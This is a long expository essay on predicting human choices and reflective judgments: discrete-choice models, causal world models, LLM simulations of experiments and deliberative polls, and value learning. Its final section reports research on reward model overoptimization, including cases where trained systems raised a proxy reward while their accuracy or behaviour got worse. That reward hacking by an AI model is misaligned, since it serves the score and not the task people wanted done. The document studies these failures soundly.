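In the early 1970s, planners in the San Francisco area wanted to know how many people would use BART, an electric railway then under construction. The usual tool was the gravity model, which predicts travel between two zones from their sizes and the travel time between them. The economist Daniel McFadden wrote in Access Magazine in 2002 that gravity models could not predict the effect of a new railway or even a rerouted bus line.

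McFadden modelled individual travellers instead. His models give each way of travelling a value v, based on features such as its cost, the waiting time and the distance to the stop. The probability that a traveller chooses option i is

e^(vᵢ)/Σ e^(vⱼ),

the same kind of formula that Agrawal and colleagues used for the Moral Machine. Because the formula treats a bus or a car as a bundle of minutes and dollars, it can also put a value on a train that nobody has ridden. With invented values of −1 for the car and −2 for the bus, 73% of travellers drive and 27% take the bus. Adding a train with a value of −3 gives it 9% of trips and leaves the car with 67% and the bus with 24%.

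McFadden's team surveyed travellers in 1972 and 1973 and interviewed them again in 1975, when BART was running. The official 1973 forecast was that BART would carry about 15% of work trips. The team predicted 6.3%, and the actual figure was 6.2%.

McFadden admits that "to some extent, we were right for the wrong reasons." The team had overestimated how willing people were to walk to a station and how many would still take the bus. The overestimate of bus use may have come from the formula itself. In the example above, the train takes 9% of the car's passengers and 9% of the bus's. If real trains attract mostly bus passengers, bus use will fall further than the formula predicts. Someone using the model to decide how many parking spaces a station needed could have made a costly mistake, even though the forecast of total ridership was nearly perfect.

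The official forecast was also a weak benchmark. McFadden says it was based very loosely on gravity calculations, "with a dollop of BART boosterism". The result is good evidence that a structural model can predict how people will respond to something new, but it doesn't show that a strong theory-free method would have done worse.

McFadden adds that economists have since become much better at forecasting demand for new products by asking people what they would choose in carefully designed hypothetical situations. The answers help economists fit a model, but they can test its forecasts only against what people actually do.

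### A school subsidy and families who never received it

In 2006, Petra Todd and Kenneth Wolpin tested a structural model against a randomized experiment. A Mexican programme called Progresa paid families whose children attended school, and the government introduced it first in villages chosen at random. Todd and Wolpin fitted a model of parents' decisions about schooling and family size without using data from after the payments began. The model's predictions of the programme's effects were similar to the experimental results.

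Researchers can learn the effect of a subsidy for attending school from families who never received one, because a child who attends school usually gives up a wage, and that wage differs between families. Let y be the family's other income, w the child's possible wage and s the subsidy. A subsidized family has y + w if the child works and y + s if the child attends school. An unsubsidized family with other income of y + s and a child's wage of w − s has the same two amounts.

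Suppose a family has $100 a month, the child could earn $30 and the subsidy is $10. The family will have $130 if the child works and $110 if the child goes to school. An unsubsidized family that has $110 and whose child could earn $20 faces the same two totals, so a researcher can use its choice to predict the first family's. Todd and Wolpin's model was more elaborate because it followed decisions over many years.

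This reasoning turns a new policy into a familiar case. A random forest given the two amounts as inputs could also make the prediction, since subsidized families would then fall within the range of its data. The theory contributes the assumption that parents respond to these amounts and not to where the money comes from. That assumption could fail if parents took the subsidy as a sign that schooling was worth more than they had thought.

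Andrews and colleagues attribute the comparison that favoured structural models for cash-transfer policies to Gechter and colleagues (2019). Todd and Wolpin's study was separate and did not test their model against a black box.

### What a predictor must learn to cope with interventions

These forecasts relied on researchers' assumptions about what causes people's choices. In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) prove that a system without any causal knowledge could not cope with a wide enough range of changed conditions.

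A causal model specifies which variables directly affect which others, and how likely each value of a variable is given its direct causes. It predicts what happens when someone intervenes to change a variable. Records of what people do are often compatible with several causal models. Suppose that 60% of residents go to street parties, and that 80% of those who go approve of late noise, compared with 30% of those who don't, so 60% of all residents approve. If going to parties makes people tolerant, persuading everyone to go will raise approval to 80%. If tolerance makes people go, approval will stay at 60%. More records of who attends and who approves would not settle which is true.

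The theorem concerns an agent that observes some facts, makes a decision and receives a score. Predicting a verdict is one such task. The agent's regret, δ, is how far its average score falls below the best possible average. Richens and Everitt consider local interventions, which change a variable by a rule that does not depend on the other variables, such as starting every party an hour later. They also consider mixtures, in which each of several interventions happens with some probability. The agent knows which change has occurred but cannot retrain.

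If the agent's regret stays below δ under all these interventions, an observer can reconstruct an approximate causal model from the agent's decisions alone. The model covers every variable that affects the score. It is exact when δ is zero, and its errors grow in proportion to δ when δ is small. The theorem excludes only tasks where the best decision is always the same and a negligible set of finely tuned environments.

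The proof relies on finding the point at which the agent's decision changes. Suppose that 80% of residents condemn a party when the neighbours have not agreed to it. An ideal predictor of a single verdict guesses "wrong", from which an observer can infer only that the share is above 50%. Now suppose that, with probability q, outside pressure makes a resident say "acceptable" whatever she thinks. The probability that she says "wrong" is then 0.8(1 − q). The predictor's guess switches when this falls to 0.5, at q = 0.375. An observer who sees only where the guess switches can recover the original share by calculating 0.5/(1 − 0.375) = 0.8.

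Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that an accurate causal model is enough to keep regret low. They give the example of a doctor who moves to a ward where all the patients have received a treatment that cures some diseases and causes side effects. She can't experiment on them to relearn her job, so she needs to know how the treatment, the diseases and the symptoms affect one another.

The theorem applies to any architecture and any method of training, so it does not favour theory-based models or simulators over theory-free predictors. If a neural network kept its regret low under all these interventions, it would have learned a causal model. The theorem rules out doing this when the data fit several causal models and there are no further assumptions to choose between them. This makes premise 2 precise for interventions, but a theory-free predictor might still overcome the limit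 by learning about causes from experiments or from text that describes them.

"Learned" here means only that the agent's decisions contain the information. The agent does not have to store it as a diagram or reach its answers the way people do. A causal model might correctly represent that consent reduces condemnation without representing what residents think when they judge a party. The theorem therefore does not support premise 3.

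The theorem's main condition is very demanding because the agent must cope with local interventions on every relevant variable. A system that only has to predict the response to a higher bus fare needs to cope with far fewer interventions. Richens and Everitt expect that an agent robust to fewer changes would have learned part of the causal model. Adding a new variable is not naturally an intervention in their sense, so the theorem may not apply to some of the most unfamiliar situations.

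It also assumes that the agent's decisions do not affect the environment, which would not hold for a forecast that people read and respond to. *General agents contain world models* (2025), a follow-up, studies agents whose actions affect the environment. It shows that an agent can be optimal without learning those effects if its goal depends only on the immediate result. A system rewarded only for its next prediction could therefore do well without learning how its predictions change people.

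### Predicting experiments before publication

The best evidence that a theory-free predictor can anticipate the effects of interventions comes from Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues' *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* (2024). They collected 70 preregistered survey experiments on representative samples of Americans, with 476 treatment effects. They had GPT-4 simulate how such samples would respond to the material in each experiment, and used the difference between the simulated answers in two conditions as the predicted effect.

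GPT-4's predictions correlated 0.85 with the actual effects and were at least as accurate as human forecasters' predictions. The correlation remained high for experiments whose results were not public when GPT-4's training data ended, so those predictions could not have been copied from published results. A later version of the study, published in *Nature* in 2026, also reports predictions for 606 effects from 15 megastudies, large studies that test many treatments at once. Correlations for these effects were lower, but similar to those of pooled expert forecasts.

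This is strong evidence against the view that theory-free predictors fail whenever the results are new to them. But a correlation doesn't measure whether the predicted effects are the right size, and as Bickley points out in a commentary on the *Nature* version, GPT-4 predicted effects about twice as large as the real ones. Suppose three messages raise vaccination rates by 1, 2 and 4 percentage points, and a model predicts 2, 4 and 8. The correlation is perfect, but a health agency that wanted an increase of at least 3 points would choose the second message as well as the third, even though the second raises rates by only 2 points. Halving the predictions would correct this, but the agency would need results from real people to know to halve them.

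The experiments were also new only in a limited sense, because present-day Americans read some material and answered questions about it, with no time to adapt to a new policy. In the coffee shop example, GPT-4's task was like predicting how customers would respond to a surprise discount, which is easier than predicting what they would do after months of permanently lower prices.

Field experiments are closer to policy settings because they measure what people do in everyday life. *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models* (Chen, Hu and Lu, 2025) reports 78% accuracy on 276 experiments from the economics literature. Accuracy was lower for experiments about ethnicity, social norms and ethical dilemmas. The model's training data may have included descriptions of some of these experiments, since they were published.

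In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues fine-tuned language models on 2.9 million responses from people in 210 experiments. This improved the models' predictions even for studies entirely absent from the fine-tuning data.

### Validating simulated participants

Few studies have tested language models on new scenarios. Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026), in *This human study did not involve human subjects*, cite a review by Anthis and colleagues of 53 studies that compared language models with human participants. Only one, by Hewitt and colleagues, compared the model's predictions with people's responses to new scenarios. In the others, the model might have seen the scenarios in training.

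Hullman and colleagues describe one way around this problem. A researcher lists all the scenarios she cares about, for instance by varying the number of players and the sums of money in a game. She then picks some at random, collects people's answers to them, and uses those answers to estimate the model's accuracy on the whole list. The estimate is valid even if the model has memorized some of the scenarios. But the method works only for scenarios she could ask people about, so it suits hypothetical cases much better than changed policies or changed judges.

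They also warn about false positives. Cui and colleagues studied 156 experiments and found that language models reproduced up to 81% of the main effects found in people, but also produced significant results for up to 83% of the effects that had not been significant in people. At those rates, a significant result in a simulation would be almost no evidence of whether an intervention works. One likely reason for the false positives is that simulated answers often vary less than real ones, which makes small differences look significant.

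Even accurate predictions can lead to wrong conclusions if the errors are related to what the researcher is studying. In a demonstration by Egami and colleagues, a model labelled 90% of cases correctly, but a regression using its labels gave an estimate with a bias of roughly 30%. The 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only about 40% of the time.

Results for individuals are mixed. Park and colleagues built simulations of 1,000 people from long interviews. The simulations predicted people's survey answers 85% as accurately as people reproduced their own answers two weeks later. If people repeated 80% of their answers, for example, the simulations would match 68%. *AI agents not ready to replace humans in behavioral research* (Gupta, 2026) reports a study in which such "digital twins" did not yet replicate the views of the people they were modelled on.

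Hullman and colleagues recommend statistical calibration for research that needs reliable estimates. This method uses a sample of real people to correct a language model's errors. Suppose the model predicts that 62% of a large population supports a proposal. The researcher also surveys a smaller sample, in which the model predicts 60% support but only 54% of people support the proposal. The model's prediction for the sample is 6 points too high, so the researcher lowers the population estimate by 6 points, to 56%.

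Calibration requires answers from people who live under the conditions in question. Some researchers hope to use language models to study past or future attitudes, for which no such answers are available. They would have to take the correction from conditions that have occurred and assume that the model's error stays the same. That assumption would be wrong for the coffee shop. The predictor made no errors during the years of occasional sales, so the correction would be zero, and the forecast for the permanent price would still be 120 bags too high.

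## What people would judge after reflection

Researchers have a similar problem when they want to predict reflective judgments, which are the judgments people would give after more information, time or argument. The recorded answers come from people who had already stopped thinking. A resident who at first condemns the New Year's party may change her mind when she notices that all the neighbours agreed to it. A researcher can observe that change by giving her another minute to think.

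Philosophers often use a much more demanding standard. In 1952 Roderick Firth proposed that an act is right if an ideal observer would approve of it. This observer knows all the non-moral facts, imagines them vividly, and is impartial, dispassionate and consistent. Peter Railton applied a similar idea to what is good for one person. In his definition, which Shemmer (2011) quotes in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, a person's good is what he would want himself to want if he were "fully and vividly informed" and free of cognitive error. In 1994 Michael Smith extended the idea to reasons for action, proposing that a person has reason to do what a fully rational version of herself would want her to do in her actual situation.

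Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, illustrates why actual wishes may not be enough with the example of a woman who desperately wants to marry her high school sweetheart but does not know that they are incompatible and that the marriage would fail. A perfect predictor of her present wishes would predict only that she wants to marry him.

### Learning the mistakes in quick answers

Let r be the average rating that people would give a case after reflection. One person's quick rating is then

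q = r + b + e,

where b is the average effect of haste on ratings of that case and e is individual variation, with variance σ². If a researcher uses the average of n quick ratings to estimate r, her expected squared error is

b² + σ²/n.

Suppose that people rate the party from −4 (very wrong) to 4 (very good). Readers who skim the story miss the line about consent and give it −2 on average, while careful readers give it 1, so b is −3. With σ = 2, the average of ten quick ratings has an expected squared error of 9.4, and averaging ten thousand reduces it only to about 9. A predictor trained on quick ratings would learn to predict −2, and it would pass a held-out test because the test ratings contain the same mistake.

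A simulator seems to avoid this problem because it can run for longer or start from better information, whereas a random forest trained on quick ratings does not improve with more running time. Reflection often corrects how a person understands the case, and a simulator can also correct its representation of the case. For example, someone who imagines being a neighbour can reread the story and notice the consent.

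The difference is smaller than it looks, because a researcher can give a predictor thinking time as an input, alongside the time of day and the loudness. If the data include people who thought for ten seconds, a minute and an hour, the predictor can learn how verdicts change over that range. It has to extrapolate only for longer times, as it does for the accident with fifty victims. Running a simulator for longer helps only if its answers change as the person's would. For example, someone who always forgets to carry will get 1,258 for Stich's sum no matter how long she works on it.

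### Predicting slow judgments from fast ones

Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues (2018), in *Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning*, built a predictor with thinking time as an input. They wanted to know whether many cheap, fast judgments could make up for a shortage of expensive, slow ones, and collected both on two tasks:

- **Fermi comparisons:** people judged statements such as "the weight of a blue whale in kilograms is less than 50,000", without looking anything up.
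- **Political claims:** people judged whether statements by American politicians and journalists were true, and could search the web. The fact-checking site PolitiFact supplied the correct answers.

Participants gave the probability that each statement was true. In the Fermi task, they had 15 seconds for a fast answer, another 60 to revise it into a medium answer, and another 180 for a slow one. For political claims, the periods were 30, 90 and 360 seconds. The researchers collected about 18,600 Fermi judgments from 619 people and about 8,000 judgments of political claims from 594.

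The algorithms had to predict slow answers that the researchers had kept back. To imitate a project that could afford few slow judgments, the researchers also hid most of those in the training data, leaving about 3% in the most severe condition. These are the mean squared errors, with probabilities on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Method | Fermi, all slow answers | Fermi, 3% | Political claims, all slow answers | Political claims, 3% |
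| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always guess 50% | 0.138 | 0.138 | 0.137 | 0.137 |
| Neural network for people and questions | 0.136 | 0.138 | 0.130 | 0.129 |
| Matching people with similar answers | 0.102 | 0.112 | 0.124 | 0.127 |
| Regression on everyone's answers to the question | 0.098 | 0.114 | 0.123 | 0.127 |
| Average answer, given the truth | 0.111 | 0.111 | 0.112 | 0.112 |

On the Fermi task, the regression reduced the typical error from about 37 percentage points to 31. The best method achieved about two thirds of the reduction in squared error with only 3% of the slow answers, which is some support for collecting fast judgments. But on political claims, no method did much better than guessing 50%.

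The regression did not use the wording of the question or the identity of the person. It relied on other people's answers to the same question, so it could not have made predictions for a question that nobody had answered. The test set was also a random sample of the whole dataset, with the same people and questions as the training set, so even a good score would have been weak evidence that the regression could predict new cases.

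The benchmark in the last row had access to the correct answers. For each statement, it predicted the average probability that people gave to true statements or to false ones, depending on which it was. On political claims it beat every real method. A current language model can work out many of these facts, so it would probably predict the slow answers better than the 2018 methods did. This approach depends on there being a truth that careful people tend towards, and a researcher who wants to predict reflective verdicts on the party has no equivalent set of correct answers.

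Evans and colleagues concluded that their dataset was unlikely to be a good testing ground. Slow answers were more accurate than fast ones, but the difference was smaller than they had hoped. This may be partly because people could stop early, so a "slow" judgment might have taken only 30 seconds. The answers also carried little information, because people were nearly certain about many easy questions and stayed close to 50% on very hard ones. Half of the participants answered five questions or fewer, which made it hard to distinguish lasting differences between people from noise. With fewer than 2,500 questions per task, the algorithms could not learn which kinds of question people find hard.

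The team also asked researchers to rate how useful machine learning papers were for their own work, a task without correct answers, but too few volunteered. Ought, the research organization that ran the project with Oxford University, has since discontinued the data-collection app, according to its *Predicting Slow Judgments*. The study therefore leaves open how well a predictor could do if reflection substantially changed people's answers.

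### Asking the same moral question again

People also change their answers when given nothing new to consider. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people which of two patients should receive the only available kidney. They ran up to ten sessions over two weeks and repeated six of the choices, changing only the order in which the patients and their features appeared.

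In the larger of two studies, with 82 participants, people gave their usual answer about 99% of the time when nearly everyone agreed on which patient to choose, and 86% to 88% of the time when opinion was divided. Slips of the hand are unlikely to explain the changed answers, because a window asked participants to confirm each choice and they went back in fewer than 2% of cases. Boerstler and colleagues also cite a study by Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong in which 8% to 20% of people changed their verdict on whether to sacrifice some people to save others.

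This instability makes the effect of reflection harder to measure. Suppose someone gives her usual answer 86% of the time, independently on each occasion. If a researcher asks her twice, the two answers will differ with probability 2 × 0.86 × 0.14, or 24%. So if a quarter of such people changed their verdict after an hour's discussion, the discussion might have had no effect. Measuring its effect would require a comparison group that answered twice without the discussion.

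*Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) repeated the kidney experiment with 404 people who completed three to five sessions. When a choice was repeated, people departed from their usual answer 6% to 20% of the time on average, depending on the choice, and more often when it was difficult. The researchers also fitted a separate model to each person's answers in each session. Two models of the same person agreed slightly less when the sessions were further apart (a correlation of −0.12), so some of the change may have been drift rather than chance.

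The drift made prediction harder. A neural network trained on a person's own choices had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for the 153 people whose answers and fitted models were both relatively unstable than for the 147 who were stable on both measures. In three of four comparisons, networks trained on a single session also became less accurate over later sessions for the unstable group.

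Many of the steadier participants came to rely on fewer features of the patients over time. They may have worked out what mattered to them, in which case a predictor should follow their later answers. Or they may have become tired and stopped reading everything, which would make their earlier answers better evidence of what they would think on reflection. Keswani and colleagues point out that choices alone cannot settle which explanation is right, and they recommend also asking people for their reasons. Training an outside predictor on more sessions would not solve this problem if the data still contained only choices.

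### Opinions after a deliberative poll

Deliberative polls come closer to measuring the effect of reflection. James Fishkin, a political scientist, developed them in the 1980s to find out what the public would think if it had a better opportunity to consider an issue. Organizers survey a random sample of citizens, give them balanced reading material, have them discuss the issue in small groups and question competing experts, and then survey them again (*DeliberationBench*, 2026). Average opinions often change substantially. But participants still judge fixed options, as *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) notes, so the polls miss any option that participants might have invented.

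Two recent studies tested whether language models can predict these changes. Wali and Tayyab (2026), in *Before You Poll with LLMs*, used America in One Room, a 2019 poll of 526 registered voters. They gave five models a description of each voter, with 13 attributes such as party, age and income, and asked for the voter's answers with and without the briefing material. The table shows the average change, on a scale from 0 to 10, in agreement with mostly critical statements about supporters of the opposing party:

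| | Change in agreement |
| --- | --- |
| Real voters | −0.21 |
| GPT-5.1 | +0.50 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −1.36 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −1.04 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −1.42 |
| DeepSeek V3 | +0.02 |

GPT-5.1 predicted that voters would become more hostile, and three other models overestimated the drop in hostility at least fivefold. A prediction of no change would have been more accurate than any of the five models' predictions.

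The comparison is somewhat unfair, because real voters also talked to one another and to experts, while the simulated ones only read. In a control condition, Wali and Tayyab replaced the briefing with encyclopedia articles on subjects such as pasta and chess, and both GPT-5.1 and Gemini shifted by −0.75. They conclude that political content triggers GPT-5.1's reversal. But irrelevant reading also made simulated voters friendlier to their opponents, by more than three times as much as deliberation did real voters. Much of the movement in such simulations may therefore have nothing to do with the arguments.

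Jang, Min and colleagues (2026), in *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, used newer models and let the simulated people debate. Their test case was a 2017 poll in South Korea on whether to resume building two nuclear reactors, Shin-Kori 5 and 6. For each of six models, they created 498 simulated citizens from real respondents' records, gave them summaries of both sides, and had them debate in groups of six for three rounds. The table gives the share who wanted to resume construction, among those who chose a side:

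| | At the start | After information | After discussion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Real panel | 57% | 59% | 59% |
| Six models (range) | 29% to 89% | 34% to 63% | 31% to 49% |

All six models predicted a final majority for halting construction, although each correctly identified the panel's real recommendation when asked directly. Using the panel's first result as the prediction would have missed the final share by about 2 percentage points, while the closest model missed it by 10.

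Jang and colleagues also ran the debates with each simulated citizen unable to see what the others said, and the final shares differed from those of the ordinary debates by at most 9 points. In another test, the simulated citizens read an argument against their own position. When the argument was labeled as coming from their own previous turn, 81% to 93% of them changed sides. They changed sides much less often when it was labeled as another participant's. Running the simulator for more rounds therefore changed many simulated citizens' positions, but apparently not through the exchange of reasons that a deliberative poll sets up.

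The simulations were less detailed than the real event, which included three days of sessions with experts and moderators, and each simulated citizen had only five personal attributes. The real panel's stability may also be misleading, because the measure leaves out undecided people and opposite changes of mind cancel out. The organizers did not release individual answers from the later surveys, so outsiders cannot check how many people switched.

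Both results are relevant to premise 4, that the judgments that matter most are about new cases or come after reflection. If deliberation usually changed opinion as little as it did in South Korea, a record of people's first answers would be a good guide to a group's judgment after reflection, though not necessarily to any one member's. Fishkin's other polls suggest that the amount of change varies a great deal with the issue.

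### Whether reflection has a single end point

All these studies stop after minutes or days, far short of full information, and two philosophers doubt that the idea of full information makes sense. Connie Rosati first objects, according to a review by Norlin (1995), that a fully informed advisor might not care about the same things as the person she advises. For example, the advisor would need an empathy that a tactless woman lacks to understand how the woman hurts her friends. The woman may then have no more reason to follow the advice than someone who hates chocolate has to order the dessert that a chocolate-loving version of herself would choose.

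Rosati's second objection is that no single viewpoint could include all the information. Some lives can be fully appreciated only by a certain kind of person. To appreciate both a life of sympathy and a life of obtuseness, an advisor would have to change so completely between them that she would have no settled character on which to base a preference.

Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, also argues that the approach is unworkable. Suppose the advisor learns about possible lives by living them one after another. The earlier lives will affect how she experiences the later ones, so falling in love for the first time in a later life will not feel like a first love. If she instead forgets each life before starting the next and recovers all the memories at the end, she will have verdicts from people with different values and will still need a way to weigh them.

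Norlin replies that Rosati shows only that a fully informed advisor is hard to imagine. He adds that her objections apply to knowing everything about one's options, not to knowing everything one is capable of knowing. The second, weaker standard also suits prediction better, because a researcher can approximate it by giving a real person good information and time to think.

Even under the weaker standard, what a person would judge after reflection may depend on the order in which she considers the arguments. Suppose a resident has no opinion about the party and will hear two equally strong arguments, one for it (+2) and one against it (−2). Like many people, she gives half weight to an argument that conflicts with what she currently thinks. If she hears the favourable argument first, she ends at 2 − 1 = 1 and accepts the party. If she hears it second, she ends at −2 + 1 = −1 and condemns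 the party, although she has the same information. She could try to correct for the order, but there are several ways to do that, and her present views may not determine which she should use.

If verdicts depend on the path in this way, "what she would judge on reflection" has no single answer, and neither a simulator nor an outside predictor can be right about it. Both could still predict how her verdicts are distributed over the paths she would regard as reasonable. If she would accept the party on 95 paths out of 100, the exceptions may matter little, but if she would accept it on 50, a confident prediction either way would be a mistake.

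Researchers can measure some of this by randomly assigning people to hear arguments in different orders, to think for a minute or a week, or to answer twice with no help, and then comparing the groups' average verdicts. Asking each person for reasons would help distinguish a change of view from fatigue. But as with other changes to the judge, these comparisons cannot show what any one person would have concluded under each condition.

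Predicting what people would judge after complete reflection from what they judge after a week is also extrapolation. Suppose that 60% of residents accept the party after an hour, 70% after a day and 73% after a week. If each further stage adds three tenths of the previous gain, acceptance will level off at 60 + 10/(1 − 0.3), or about 74%. This forecast assumes that the gains will keep shrinking at the same rate, and a persuasive argument that nobody raised during the first week could make it wrong.

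## What value learning would need from a predictor

Value learning means building a system that works out what people value from what they say and do, usually so that it can act on those values. In most of the tests so far, people outside the system chose the cases, such as the experimenters who drew the gambles. A system that acts on predicted approval chooses its own cases. It searches for the options it expects people to like most, and these include the ones it overrates. The search therefore causes a covariate shift towards cases where the predictor overestimates approval.

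### Choosing one plan out of 1,000

Suppose a town council asks a system to pick one of 1,000 plans for New Year's Eve. Let X be how much residents would approve of a plan, and let the system's prediction be X + Z, where Z is its error. X and Z are independent, and each follows a normal (bell-shaped) distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The system has no overall bias, and its predictions have a correlation of 0.71 with actual approval.

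The highest of the 1,000 predictions will be about 4.58 on average. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give a formula for what such an option is really worth. With both means at zero, it is

E[X | prediction] = prediction × Var(X)/(Var(X) + Var(Z)).

Here the fraction is one half, so the chosen plan is worth 2.29 and the other 2.29 of its predicted value is error. The residents get less than the system predicted, but they still do much better than with an average plan, which is worth 0. The best of the 1,000 plans would be worth 3.24. Under these assumptions, a longer search always helps, though by less than the system predicts.

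The result changes if the errors are larger for unusual plans. Suppose 990 plans resemble past ones, and the predictor's errors on them have a standard deviation of 0.5. The other ten are unlike anything in its data, and its errors on them have a standard deviation of 5. One of those ten then gets the highest score more than 90% of the time.

| Predictor and search | Correlation with real approval, all plans | Average real value of the chosen plan |
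| --- | --- | --- |
| Equal errors, 1,000 plans | 0.71 | 2.3 |
| Large errors on ten plans, 1,000 plans | 0.82 | 0.5 |
| Same predictor, 20 plans picked at random | 0.82 | 1.6 |
| Same predictor, only the 990 familiar plans | 0.82 | 2.9 |

The second predictor would score higher on a held-out test, but it picks much worse plans. Its choices also get worse as the search gets longer, because a longer search is more likely to include unfamiliar plans, while a search through 20 plans usually includes none. A simulator with the same errors would pick the same plans.

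The harm from a predictor's errors depends on whether they favour particular options. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a predictor which overrates every option by the same amount still ranks them correctly.

### What happened when researchers optimized learned rewards

AI companies train assistants with reward models that predict which of two responses a person would prefer. The assistant learns to produce responses that score highly. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that the assistant generates these responses itself and their distribution changes as it learns, so the reward model has to judge responses that its training data may not have covered.

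Gao and colleagues measured the effect with a large "gold" reward model in place of people. They trained smaller reward models on its choices, generated n responses to each prompt, and kept the one that a smaller model scored highest. The gold score R of the chosen response followed the formula

R = d(α − βd), with d = √(ln n − (n − 1)/n).

With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, R is 0.83 for ten responses, peaks at 1.00 for about 150, and falls to 0.66 for 60,000. The researchers chose the formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 responses and used it to predict results for up to 60,000. They note that independent, normally distributed errors cannot explain the decline. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found a similar rise and fall in methods that train an assistant on preferences without a separate reward model.

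More data helps, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove that in a simple model the average gain from optimization is at most

σ√(2 × min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)}).

Here σ is the spread of the true values, K is how far the optimized system may depart from the original, M is the number of human comparisons, and p is the share of responses that are relevant to a given prompt. If p is 1, raising M from 600 to 300,000 raises the limit the data places on the gain by only 37%, and if p is 0, no amount of data allows any gain.

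The model makes the pessimistic assumption that comparing two responses reveals nothing about a third. But growth was similarly slow in experiments on 128 new prompts, which again used a large reward model in place of people. The exact formula is less certain, because one without the square root fitted some of the results equally well.

In two recent cases, a score rose while behavior got worse in ways the score did not capture. *Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a legal reasoning model trained on a proxy reward. Between steps 15 and 45, the proxy reward rose from −0.350 to −0.088, while accuracy on 84 held-out examples fell from 50% to 33%. By the end of training, accuracy on a larger set had fallen by 43 percentage points, and the answers had become longer, with more citations and legal jargon. *CriticHack* (2026) reports a subtler failure in simulated robots trained on a learned visual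 reward. They completed more tasks, so the success rate alone showed an improvement, but they also handled the wrong object more often.

### Why perfect prediction would not be enough

In 2015 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argued that value learning would remain hard even if prediction were perfect. He imagined a system with unlimited computing power and a table of everything a person would do after any sequence of observations. The table would cover every new case, but the system would still have to work out, at least roughly, what the person wants. Christiano called this the *easy* goal inference problem because it assumes away every other difficulty, and he thought it was wide open.

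A system that copies a person's choices also copies her mistakes, so it can never do better than she does. To help her do better, it needs a way to identify which of her choices to discard, and a more accurate table of her choices does not contain that information. Christiano calls the model of her mistakes "the main affair". He accepts that a simple error model works in narrow domains such as driving from one place to another, but doubts that it would work for designing a city.

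For the system to use the answer she would give after careful reflection, someone has to decide which entries in the table count as reflection. The table also contains what she would say after a week with a skilled propagandist, and deciding which entries count already separates good judgments from mistakes.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person by a reward function R, which represents what she wants, and a planner p, which turns wants into actions. A pair fits if p(R) gives exactly her behaviour. They prove that for any behaviour and any R, some planner p makes the pair fit.

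Take the person who always forgets to carry and so adds 123, 456 and 789 to get 1,258. All of these pairs fit:

| What she wants | How she acts on it | What a helper would write |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The correct total | Adds, but forgets to carry | 1,368 |
| Nothing | Follows her habits whatever she wants | Anything |
| To write the digits she writes | Perfectly | 1,258 |
| To write any other digits | Always does the worst thing for her goal | Anything but 1,258 |
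| Any total except the correct one | Acts as if she wanted the opposite, and forgets to carry | Anything but 1,368 |

The usual remedy is to prefer the simplest explanation, which Armstrong and Mindermann define as the shortest computer program. They show that this does not work. Any pair that fits can generate her behaviour, so no pair can be much shorter than the shortest program for the behaviour alone. The pairs in the second, third and fourth rows are only a few symbols longer than that program, so they are among the simplest. The pair in the last row is the pair in the first row with two minus signs added, so the two are almost the same length.

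They also argue, but do not prove, that the sensible first row is considerably longer than the simplest pairs, because it must specify which habits are mistakes. One objection is that the sensible pair could still be the shortest way to account for her behaviour, just as the laws of physics may be the shortest account of what happened even though they also imply what would have happened in experiments that nobody ran. But this gives little reason to prefer the first row to its opposite, the last row. The first can be shorter by only a few symbols, and a different programming language could reverse that difference.

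### Assumptions and evidence that can separate them

Armstrong and Mindermann don't conclude that the problem is hopeless. People constantly infer what others want, and often agree, so they must share assumptions about what counts as roughly rational. A machine could use them too. Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, assume that people plan only a limited way ahead, act, and then plan again. This lets their system infer goals even from plans that fail. For example, someone who walks to a locked door and turns back for the key probably wanted to get through the door.

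Behaviour alone could not support the inference without the assumption, so the inference is only as reliable as the assumption. If the person did want a walk, more data interpreted in the same way could make the system confident of the wrong goal.

Evidence about how a person reaches a decision may also help. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice has a strong poker hand against Bob, who is betting confidently, and she calls his bet. She might want money, and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she might want to charm Bob by letting him win, and have judged from his confidence that he will. The two goals are exact opposites in this situation, but both lead her to call. Someone who could read Alice's decision procedure would see whether it estimates her chances from the cards and calls when they are high, or from Bob's manner and calls when they are low.

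This gives a simulator a possible advantage unrelated to predictive accuracy. An outside predictor can forecast Alice's call perfectly without distinguishing the two goals, whereas a simulator that reproduces her procedure would differ internally depending on which goal she has. But its builder would have to know that the procedure is hers and which part of it represents the chance of winning, and nobody has labelled the parts of a brain. Watching Alice play other hands, as people do in practice, could also help distinguish the goals, but interpreting those hands requires assumptions about her planning too.

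### When people's own judgments break down

Wei Dai, who writes about AI safety, has raised a different problem. Machine learning systems often fail on inputs unlike their training data, and Dai sees no reason to expect human values to be more robust, since people formed their moral intuitions in a narrow range of situations. If a computer game unexpectedly evolved creatures that seemed to be sentient, a player's judgment about whether she may switch it off might be close to arbitrary. So might her judgment about whether it matters if she saves the game first but never plans to resume it, or if identical creatures are living in another copy.

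A perfect simulator would reproduce those arbitrary answers. Searching for the option with the highest simulated approval could then find something the person herself would approve of by mistake, such as an irresistible but empty entertainment or a persuasive bad argument. In the council's example, Z would include the residents' own mistakes as well as the predictor's.

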